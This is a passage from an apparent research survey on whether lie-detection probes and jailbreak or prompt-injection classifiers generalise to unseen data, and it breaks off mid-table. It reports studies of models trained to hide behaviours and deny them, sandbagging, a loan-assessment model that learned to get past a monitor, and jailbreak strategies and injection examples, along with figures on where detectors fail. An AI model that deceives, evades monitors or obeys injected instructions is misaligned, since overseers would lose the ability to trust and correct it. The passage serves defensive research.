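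Detectors scored near chance in many of these settings, according to a summary by Cooney and colleagues. Scores were measured in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, for which guessing gives 0.5. The detectors that did poorly included activation probes of the type Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced, and classifiers that use the model's answers to unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie. Both typically learn from one simple source of lies, so the low scores again show that narrow training weakens detectors. The benchmark has since become a common target for people building lie detectors. In July 2026, 19 teams competed on a leaderboard modelled on it, according to the research group EleutherAI, which took part.

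Cooney and colleagues built a more demanding test of lies instilled by training. They fine-tuned 13 models to behave in some hidden way, such as inventing citations on AI safety questions, and to deny it. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding. The instruction-trained probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt led the base models to tell, but only 0.52 on the trained lies. For a probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?", the figure fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers trained each probe afresh on the model it would monitor, so a mismatch between models can't explain the drop.

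Part of the drop came from the threshold. The instruction-trained probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, well above chance, so it often ranked lies above honest replies but flagged few lies at the chosen threshold.

### Labels that may not mark lies

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with enough confidence. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

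Much misleading behaviour involves no such attempt. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing about some nationalities more harshly, and its summaries would look the same in either case.

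Roleplay adds a second ambiguity, because a model that treats an exchange as fiction may, like an actor, have no intention of deceiving anyone. MASK, the model honesty benchmark that supplied the factual and roleplay settings of Hopkins and colleagues, includes a prompt that casts the model as a guard hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher.

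A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when asked to stop roleplaying. A researcher who compares a neutral answer with one given under pressure would count both cases as contradictions, though the first may be a sincere mistake.

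Another problem with the harm-pressure setting of Liars' Bench is that wrong answers may not be attempts to deceive. In an early version, Gemma 3 27B sometimes gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so to disrupt their plans, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to mislead them. Smith and colleagues think it may have been combining its tendency to refuse with an instruction to reply with one letter. The same problem may affect the results of Hopkins and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same model and used a similar setting, in which a user asks about password cracking and says they want to get into their boss's email.

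When GPT-5 reviewed Hopkins and colleagues' labels, it changed about 25% of them overall and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a text differently when it appears to be the model's own. Many of the original sycophancy labels were wrong because the first labelling scheme counted every change towards the user's opinion as a lie, even though a hint about that opinion can change an uncertain model's answer at random in either direction. The revised labels are also uncertain. On roughly ten examples from each category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time for deception games and 100% of the time for sycophancy.

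Cooney and colleagues audited the harm-pressure data in Liars' Bench, using a model trained not to refuse harmful questions. The model's judgements differed from the labels for 13% of the Llama-3.3-70B replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If the labels were wrong in all these cases, a perfect lie detector would agree with 87% of the honest labels and 66% of the lie labels, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. The auditing model surely made some mistakes, so a perfect detector would probably score higher.

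### Three explanations for the failed transfer

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. Under any of them, a detector could score well on familiar lies by learning the surface form of each setting.

One explanation is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, one process may pick the starred option while another writes a justification from the content of the question. If the two share no information, the model isn't hiding anything, and training on "Did you lie?" can't teach it to report a cause it can't detect. In support, the team found that models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than whether they had. Cooney and colleagues also found that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to hidden behaviours it did not have in 17.5 to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

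This explanation fits the star setting much better than it fits factual lies, where the model has already stated the truth in a neutral context. Larger models can also often detect when something has swayed them. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. They asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, both their most complex probe and the model's own reply separated swayed answers from sincere ones almost perfectly. They had first removed the model's written reasoning, so neither the probe nor the model could rely on it.

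Another possibility is that some labelled lies are reflexes, not attempts to mislead. An unsure model may agree with the user because of how the question is framed. The labelling rules make this likely, since they required GPT-5 to judge whether a statement conflicts with the evidence and not to infer intent. Reflexes learned for different situations may have nothing in common inside the model, in which case there would be no shared signal for a detector to learn from broader training. Qwen3-235B's near-perfect score is only weak evidence against this, because a large model can apply the same rule to the text and agree with GPT-5's labels whether or not there was any intent to deceive.

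The last explanation is that pressure changes the model's beliefs. A model playing a spokesperson may represent the company's story as true while playing the part. A detector trained on such examples would learn to spot the change of role. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a case that makes this plausible. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with users on the free plan. Their probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 when the system prompt described a business customer. On the free plan, it classified nearly all of the model's denials of the same goal as honest. They suggest that the free-plan persona may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case those denials would be sincere.

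If the first explanation is right, a separate model that reads the transcript should do better than self-report. If either of the other two is right, the remedy is better labels. Adding more settings of the same sort would not help much in any of the three cases.

### Why breadth helped with truthfulness but not with lies

Liu and colleagues found that training on more tasks improved the detection of false answers, while Hopkins and colleagues found no gain from combining types of lie. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

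| | Truthfulness | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether an answer is correct | Whether a model contradicts its own belief |
| Kinds in training | 41 datasets from 14 tasks | Half of the lie types, from 12 settings |
| Method | Linear probes and a fine-tuned detector | Fine-tuned detectors |
| Model | Llama-2-7b | Gemma-3 |
| Labels | Set when the examples were made | GPT-5's judgement after a contradiction |

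A shortage of training examples is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the lie detectors made most of their gains within 400 examples and the truthfulness probes needed only ten per dataset.

The choice of method is also unlikely to be the main cause. In the truthfulness experiments, fine-tuning benefited from broader data and beat the probes on unseen tasks. Broader data has also failed to help probes for lies. Cooney and colleagues retrained the instruction-based probe on the more varied instruction pairs from *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, who favour matching a probe to each type of deception. Across some thirty models, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for 10 models and fell for 19, with changes of up to 0.13 in a single model. Moustafa and colleagues trained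 linear probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and found that mixing did not reliably improve detection and might blur the signal.

Nor does the weakness of the Gemma models explain the difference, since breadth helped with truthfulness on an older and smaller model.

Label noise needs a closer look. Suppose a fraction q of the labels in each class is wrong at random, and a perfect detector scores every true lie above every honest answer. A random example labelled as a lie then outranks a random one labelled honest with probability (1 − q)², and the two tie with probability 2q(1 − q). Counting a tie as half gives

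AUROC = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q.

The score of 0.95 on trained types therefore means that at most about 5% of those labels can be randomly wrong. For random errors alone to produce an AUROC of 0.70 on the other types, about 30% of their labels would have to be wrong. Random errors could explain the gap only if they were concentrated in the types left out of training, which is possible for a category as unstable as self-sycophancy but unlikely for all of them.

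The arithmetic can't rule out systematic errors in the labels. If a setting's labels actually mark agreement with the user, or a change of role, a detector can predict them almost perfectly within that setting without learning anything about lying. The score of 0.95 is what we would expect if this were happening.

Training on too few kinds of lie may also explain these misses, because nobody has trained these lie detectors on dozens of settings. But the number of kinds is probably not the only factor. With enough transcripts, the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues detected hidden sabotage about as well after training on 14 families as on 28. Those families share one precise definition of a falsehood and have very few wrong labels. The probes also detected some lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. They were tested on eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them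 from Cooney and colleagues, and on five of the eight they separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997. However, comparing the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, so the varied training data may have contributed little to this result.

The target is therefore the hardest difference to dismiss. "Correct" means much the same in a trivia question and a summary, whereas the lie settings group together threats, flattery, fiction and confabulation. To separate the effect of the target from that of the number of kinds, researchers would need to hold the definition of a lie fixed, verify the model's belief in every example, and then raise the number of settings from a few to several dozen. As a step in this direction, Cooney and colleagues propose training detectors on a varied collection of models that have learned to deceive.

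## Whether deception has one internal signature

Training a detector on more kinds of lie can help it catch new kinds only if the lies have something in common inside the model. Researchers hold three main views about this. The shared-direction view is that every kind of deception shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction, and a probe trained on enough kinds will find that direction. The separate-signals view is that flattery, concealment and sandbagging leave different traces, so each needs its own detector. The buried-signal view is that a common trace exists, but ordinary training teaches the detector shortcuts instead, because they predict the label more easily.

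One formula covers all three. For deception of kind k, let d_k be the average activations of deceptive replies minus the average activations of honest ones. Then

d_k = g + v_k + c_k,

where g is common to all deception, v_k is peculiar to deception of kind k, and c_k comes from shortcuts, such as a habit of starting every lie with "No". Averaging over many kinds tends to cancel the v_k, leaving g and any shortcut that all the kinds share. The views differ over which term is large, and so they predict different results from adding kinds:

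| View | Effect of a new training kind on kinds still unseen | One probe trained on all available kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction (large g) | Almost any new kind helps | Works on unseen kinds too |
| Separate signals (large v_k) | Helps only with close relatives | Works only on trained kinds and their relatives |
| Buried signal (large c_k) | Helps if it breaks a shortcut | Works on unseen kinds once the shortcuts are broken |

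### Evidence for a shared direction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

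If shortcuts are negligible and the other parts are at right angles, a cosine of 0.5 means that g is as long as v_k. The direction from one kind of lie would have a cosine of 0.71 with g, and an average over ten kinds would reach 0.95. This case favours breadth, but it is optimistic because GPT-5 mini wrote all the scenarios in a similar format, which may account for some of the overlap.

Probes transferred in both directions, but better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones. Those trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed lies, while those trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Spontaneous lies are therefore the better choice for a developer who can collect only one kind. The signal shared by the two settings also seems to carry little detail about the type of deception. When Luikham trained probes on instructed replies to distinguish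 fabrication, omission and honesty, the probes correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which did well on every type it was trained on, also seems to support a shared direction. But such a probe would exist even if the types had nothing in common. Suppose each of K types has its own direction v_k, all at right angles. The sum

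w = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

separates honest from deceptive replies of every trained type, because w·v_k equals the squared length of v_k, which is positive. For a new type, w·v_(K+1) is zero and the probe guesses. Success on trained types therefore fits the separate-signals view equally well, and only a test on an unseen type can tell the two views apart.

The paper argues that general and specific directions exist side by side. The researchers trained a probe on all types of deception, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the type. After removing the shared directions, they could still train an accurate probe for each type, but each performed close to chance on the other types.

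The paper also reports that a measure of similarity between two probes, a and b, predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The measure is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Ordinary cosines count thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary, and this measure gives those little weight. It is a useful correction, but it is also exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If b was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores agree with b's must do well too. The measure can't tell a developer in advance how a probe will do on an unknown kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

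How much the internal signatures of different types of deception differ can depend on the model's training. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on lies told to please a user in the base version, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. Training data that covers the types of deception well in one version of a model may therefore cover them less well in the next.

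### Matching probes to types of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues make the best-known case for separate detectors in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B using the instruction-based recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0% and the facts for 4.5%.

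These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The instructions ranged from telling white lies to forging evidence, while every set of facts was a list of about 200 short statements. Still, the sets covered a dozen forms, including comparisons, causal chains and conditional statements, and switching between them made little difference. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes respond to the intent the instruction creates rather than the statement's subject. They advise developers to focus on types of deceptive intent rather than on collecting varied facts.

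They next wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. Of all the probes they trained, the one that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 type-specific probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

The 0.797 figure is a ceiling because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data, so part of the gain is luck. The smallest dataset has 54 replies, and at that size an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes made independent errors on that dataset, the best would score about 0.12 too high on average. The real bias is smaller, since probes tested on the same replies make similar errors and most of the datasets are larger. When Natarajan and colleagues split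 each dataset in two, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but finding them this way requires labelled examples of the deception the developer wants to catch.

A check on synthetic data removes that advantage. For each of the 16 types, the researchers prompted a model to deceive in that way or to refrain, using different wording from the training instructions. They tested the probe written for that type, chosen before they saw any scores. This probe beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 types and ranked among the top three for 8, where chance would give about 3. Choosing a probe by type can therefore work when the developer knows the type beforehand. The test is fairly easy, though, because an instruction to deceive in a particular way produced both the training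 contrast and the test lies.

A developer can't know in advance which type of lie a deployed model will tell, but could run all 16 probes and flag any reply that at least one of them flags. If each probe had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

Fewer than sixteen probes may be enough to capture the model's internal signals. The probes' scores fell into four clusters. White lies, evasion and forgery were in one cluster, bluffing, concealment and overt lies were in another, and the probe for counterfeit sources was on its own. Many of the probes scored highly on some synthetic types, and Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes may partly be detecting a shared signal of deceptive intent.

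The results also don't show whether broad training helps. Each probe was trained on a single pair of instructions, so 0.721 is the score of the best narrow probe, not of one trained on all the types together. Matching the probe to the type of deception also leaves most of the problem unsolved. The best type-specific probe for sandbagging reached 0.657, while probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

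Other evidence for separate signals is weaker. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained another, and counted between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. But all of these came from one task, arguing for right or wrong answers to factual questions. Many directions for one kind of deception suggest that the model stores the same information redundantly, and don't imply that each kind needs its own detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on falsification, and the three probes combined had an AUROC of 0.943 on all three kinds. Most of the positive examples are falsification, so the combined score is little evidence of how well the probes detect the other two.

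### Finding a signal under shortcuts

If training obscures a shared signal, a developer should be able to recover it without adding new kinds of deception to the data. Yoo and Skapars tried this with the roleplay data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, where an ordinary probe transfers unevenly. They used principal components, which summarise activations with fewer numbers. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component might track whether a reply begins with "No", or how much detail it gives. They kept the first 100 components, so 100 numbers described each reply instead of several thousand.

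They then searched for the components that transfer. Starting with none, they tried adding each component, trained a probe on the roleplay replies, and kept the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled insider-trading reports. They repeated this until adding components stopped helping, then tested the final probe on reports not used in the search. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929, close to that of a probe trained on the reports themselves. On sandbagging, it rose from 0.606 to 0.832.

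The target examples only helped choose the components, and the probe's weights came entirely from the roleplay data. One narrow dataset therefore contained nearly enough information to detect concealed insider trading, once the other components were excluded. A probe limited to the components that an ordinary roleplay probe weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as one using the full activations.

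A developer facing a new kind of lie has no labelled examples to guide such a search. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed GPT-5-mini the roleplay examples at both extremes of each component and asked how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, from 1 to 10. Nothing scored above 6, so they kept the 19 components that scored 6 in two separate runs. On insider-trading reports this gave an AUROC of 0.881. The share of the gap it closed is

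(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 78%.

On sandbagging, the AUROC reached only 0.662, which closes 25% of the gap. GPT-5-mini favoured components such as one that contrasts denying and deflecting with giving specific details. This may explain the difference, because that contrast describes a trader hiding a crime better than it describes a model choosing wrong answers on a test.

It is less clear that the search found one shared signal. In searches on the full datasets, no component was useful for all three targets, and the two insider-trading tasks had no useful components in common. A common signal is still possible, because different sets of components can carry the same information, but separate signals for each target would produce the same pattern. The study also covers only one small model and one training dataset.

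Well-chosen training data can also expose a shortcut. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many earlier lie-detection probes partly detect whether a reply follows its instructions. In one test, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must compare the correct answer "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, with the wrong answer "[11]", which follows it. A probe trained on true and false statements, with and without negation, had an AUROC of 0.105 on this test, so it usually ranked wrong answers that followed the instructions as more truthful than correct answers that didn't.

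The researchers' own probe used much the same data plus questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that obeying means stating a falsehood. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test, which is unsurprising because the added examples break the same link between truth and obedience. Its result on characters such as flat-earthers is more informative. When true and false answers both followed the same character description, its AUROC was 0.976, up from 0.885 for the earlier probe. The probe with 129,776 training replies reached 0.901 there but only 0.032 on the obedience test. Adding one kind of training example chosen to contradict the shortcut therefore removed it, which a large dataset alone had not done.

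That favours the buried-signal view, although the target was false statements, not deception in general. There may also be shortcuts that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, a probe based on asking the model whether it lied passed all the researchers' shortcut tests almost perfectly, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when the answers followed a character description.

### New styles and new types of deception

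More varied training data can fix one kind of failure without fixing another. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text like their training data. When Kumar had the models reply in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet, a robot and an academic, the mean AUROC fell to 0.485 for the 27B model's probe, slightly worse than guessing, and to 0.759 for the 4B model's probe.

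Kumar then trained probes on the ordinary text plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.983 for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model. Adding styles also added examples, but the extra volume probably doesn't explain the result, because the original probe was already almost perfect on ordinary text. The varied styles seem to have taught the probe to ignore style in general, even unseen ones. So the larger model had an internal signal that survived the change of style, and the narrow training data had kept the original probe from detecting it.

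Transfer between types of deception remained poor. The three datasets covered false answers given on instruction, deceptive roleplay, and statements that contradict what the model says it believes when asked neutrally. AUROCs for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another went as low as 0.147. To check whether the signal was at a different layer in each dataset, Kumar retrained the probes in the 12B and 27B models at the layer that worked best for the test dataset, but transfer got slightly worse. Kumar concludes that the types differ in the geometry of their activations.

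The two results are compatible because changing the style and changing the dataset alter different things. A lie in pirate slang still comes from an instruction to lie, with only the wording changed. Moving from that lie to a roleplay changes the reason for deceiving, the format and sometimes the meaning of the label. In the formula, varied styles shrink the part of c_k that comes from wording but give the probe no examples of another type's v_k. Developers should therefore collect examples in more styles if they are worried about users who write oddly, and examples with more motives if they are worried about new reasons for lying.

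Kumar doesn't test whether broader training would fix the second failure. The style experiment used only false answers given on instruction, and Kumar didn't train a probe on two of the datasets to see whether it worked better on the third. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labeled "deceptive" may also have been correct, because the models sometimes gave the right answer despite being told to lie. The probes may therefore detect the instruction to lie more than the lie itself.

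The study also claims to reject the idea that deception is a single direction, because a probe limited to one principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more recovered the signal. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The test shows only that deception is not the direction along which activations vary most. The failed transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction.

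In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one of three subject areas had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. All the lies followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template. The facts also had little effect in the experiments of Natarajan and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that training on a new subject adds little when the reason for lying and the format stay the same.

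### Pooled training data and lies about knowledge

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) test the three views more directly in *The Geometry of Lies*. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting "persona direction" uses no labelled lies from the test data. On three of the four models they studied, it ranked lies in the Liars' Bench collection better than probes trained on a single dataset did.

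On Llama-3.3-70B, they also trained a probe on several datasets together and tested it on a dataset left out of training. Except on one dataset, the pooled probe did about as well as the persona direction, with both averaging about 0.92. This result is encouraging for broad training, since training on a handful of kinds of deception was enough to detect most of the others. By contrast, the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues did not get better at detecting new types of lie when trained on more types.

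The exception is a dataset in which the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can answer, so a lie and an honest denial can have the same wording. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, none of their persona directions separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions did.

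They had tried to prepare for this case by adding characters who hide what they know, along with honest counterparts. The persona direction's score on the whole dataset rose, but this was because the added examples had led it to track the wording of a denial. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge is enough to give an AUROC of 0.916. The improved score would have misled anyone who didn't compare replies with identical wording.

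Another direction worked better on these lies. The researchers gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and placed the same denial after each. Because the denial was the same, the difference in activations reflected what the model knew, or at least some difference between the questions. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Detecting a lie about knowledge may depend on a signal that other kinds of lie lack, as the separate-signals view predicts.

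A developer could still use one detector to pick up several signals. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose more complex probes partly because deception may lie along many directions. Their most complex probe is a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and tokens, so it can respond to different patterns in different conversations. They tested it on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training distribution, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Since every lie came from one model and every honest denial from the other, some difference between the models unrelated to deception could have contributed to these results.

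## Jailbreak and prompt-injection classifiers on unseen data

Researchers who build misuse detectors have many public datasets to pool, and labelling misuse is easier than labelling lies because nobody has to work out what a model believes. Besides plainly harmful requests, these datasets contain two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get help that a model would normally refuse, for instance by presenting a harmful request as part of a roleplay. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model is processing for someone else, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will obey it. The planted instruction need not mention anything dangerous. For example, a detector that looks for talk of weapons or hacking would miss an instruction to send the user's search history to a stranger.

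### The drop on unseen datasets

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections. It pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts also include plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract a secret password, while the harmless ones are mostly emails, questions and everyday instructions. Two of the datasets are so similar that Fomin merged them for testing, leaving 17.

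Ordinary five-fold cross-validation trains on four-fifths of the pooled prompts and tests on the rest, so the same datasets appear in both training and test. By this measure, linear probes on all four of Fomin's main models had an AUROC above 0.99. On unseen datasets, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across models, the drop ranged from 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. A probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B did no better than the one on Llama-3.1-8B, reaching 0.910 on unseen datasets.

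The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The InjecAgent score is less impressive than it looks, because all of that dataset's prompts are malicious and the wholly harmless datasets consist of emails and ordinary requests. A probe that flagged every tool call would do just as well. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. When a format is entirely new to a detector, whether the detector flags it may be largely a matter of luck.

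Changing the token at which the probe reads activations improved detection on some datasets and reduced it on others. Reading the last token of the whole prompt, instead of the last token of the user's message, raised detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but cut it from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail, the dataset of instructions hidden in emails. A developer couldn't have known which position to choose without examples from the new dataset.

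The pooled figure also understates the problem, because some harmless datasets are easy even when unseen. The probe correctly passed 99.6% of the prompts in one collection of everyday instructions, but on a dataset with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Some of these losses come from a badly placed threshold, but the AUROC fell too, which means the probe also ranked the prompts less accurately.

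Existing detectors are just as uneven. In Fomin's results, two of them did badly on attacks outside their purpose. LlamaGuard, a Meta model for moderating conversations, flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the harmful requests.

### Shortcuts in pooled datasets

Because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one label, a detector can do well in cross-validation just by identifying which dataset an example comes from. Always predicting each dataset's more common label would give 95% accuracy on BIPIA, the largest dataset, and about 90% overall.

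The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier on the model's internal features to identify which of 18 sources each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

To see whether the attack detector relied on such cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Fomin then checked how much the detector's weight on each feature depended on any one dataset. If feature j has weight w_j when all the datasets are in training and w_j^(−i) when dataset i is left out, its retention is

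r_j = min over i of (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.4 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.2. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. Three datasets containing only malicious prompts accounted for 11 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama. Six of the 14 fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a developer who checked only how often they fired would have mistaken them for good signs of an attack.

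The percentages depend on the cutoff, and on Llama they range from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap supplies almost all of the password-extraction attempts, so a feature that correctly recognised them would lose much of its weight when Mosscap was left out. Some of these "shortcuts" may be real signals of an attack that only one dataset contains, in which case it would be better to add more datasets of that attack than to remove the feature.

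Removing the 14 shortcut features only lowered the mean AUROC on Llama from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular features cause the drop on unseen datasets.

Seven standard remedies also failed. They changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
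|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

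The worst of the remedies Fomin tested deleted the directions that identify datasets. This raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry some of the information that separates attacks from harmless prompts. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, and one of them might do more with better tuning. But the failure fits a theoretical result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that a method can discard every shortcut only if it has more kinds of data than the shortcuts have dimensions.

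Adding a dataset to broaden the training data can also introduce a new shortcut. If every prompt in the dataset is malicious, any quirk of its formatting predicts the label, and the detector learns the quirk. The quirk is no longer predictive when half the prompts are harmless and share the same formatting. Mixed labels don't fully solve the problem, though, because the gap between cross-validation and the unseen-dataset test was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

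### Leaving out whole types of attack

When Fomin left whole categories of attack out of training, the effect on accuracy depended on the category. For plainly harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were missing, so training on each had helped the detector with the other. For jailbreaks, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. Despite their shared label, training on one jailbreak dataset seems to have helped little with the other, though some of the mixed datasets that stayed in training also contain jailbreaks.

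Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) reported much better results on unseen attacks in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts. They sorted the jailbreaks by strategy, such as playing a character or claiming a special mode without restrictions, and left one strategy out of training at a time. The AUROC stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 on all five strategies they tested. The detector missed none of the jailbreaks for two strategies, 4% for two others, and 8% for ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is the moral thing to do.

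Hawkins and colleagues attribute much of this success to similar jailbreaks that remained in the training data. Three of the five strategies belong to one broader family, and the detector did worst on ethical appeals, the strategy least like the others. The test is also easier than Fomin's because all the ordinary prompts and nearly all the jailbreaks come from a single collection, so the detector was tested on a new strategy from a familiar source. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned most of the strategy labels, so some prompts of the excluded strategy probably stayed in the training data.

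An experiment with more distinct attacks had a very different outcome. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses the probabilities a model assigns to the most likely options for the first five tokens of its reply. They trained it on one or two attacks and tested it on five, using Vicuna, an open-weight chat model with 13 billion parameters. The five attacks fall into three families. GCG and Adaptive use the model's gradients to optimise part of the prompt, PAIR and PAP use a language model to write or rewrite the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves readable text by trial and selection. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

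| Tested on | Trained on GCG | Trained on GCG and AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0 | 97.7 | 34.0 | 99.0 |
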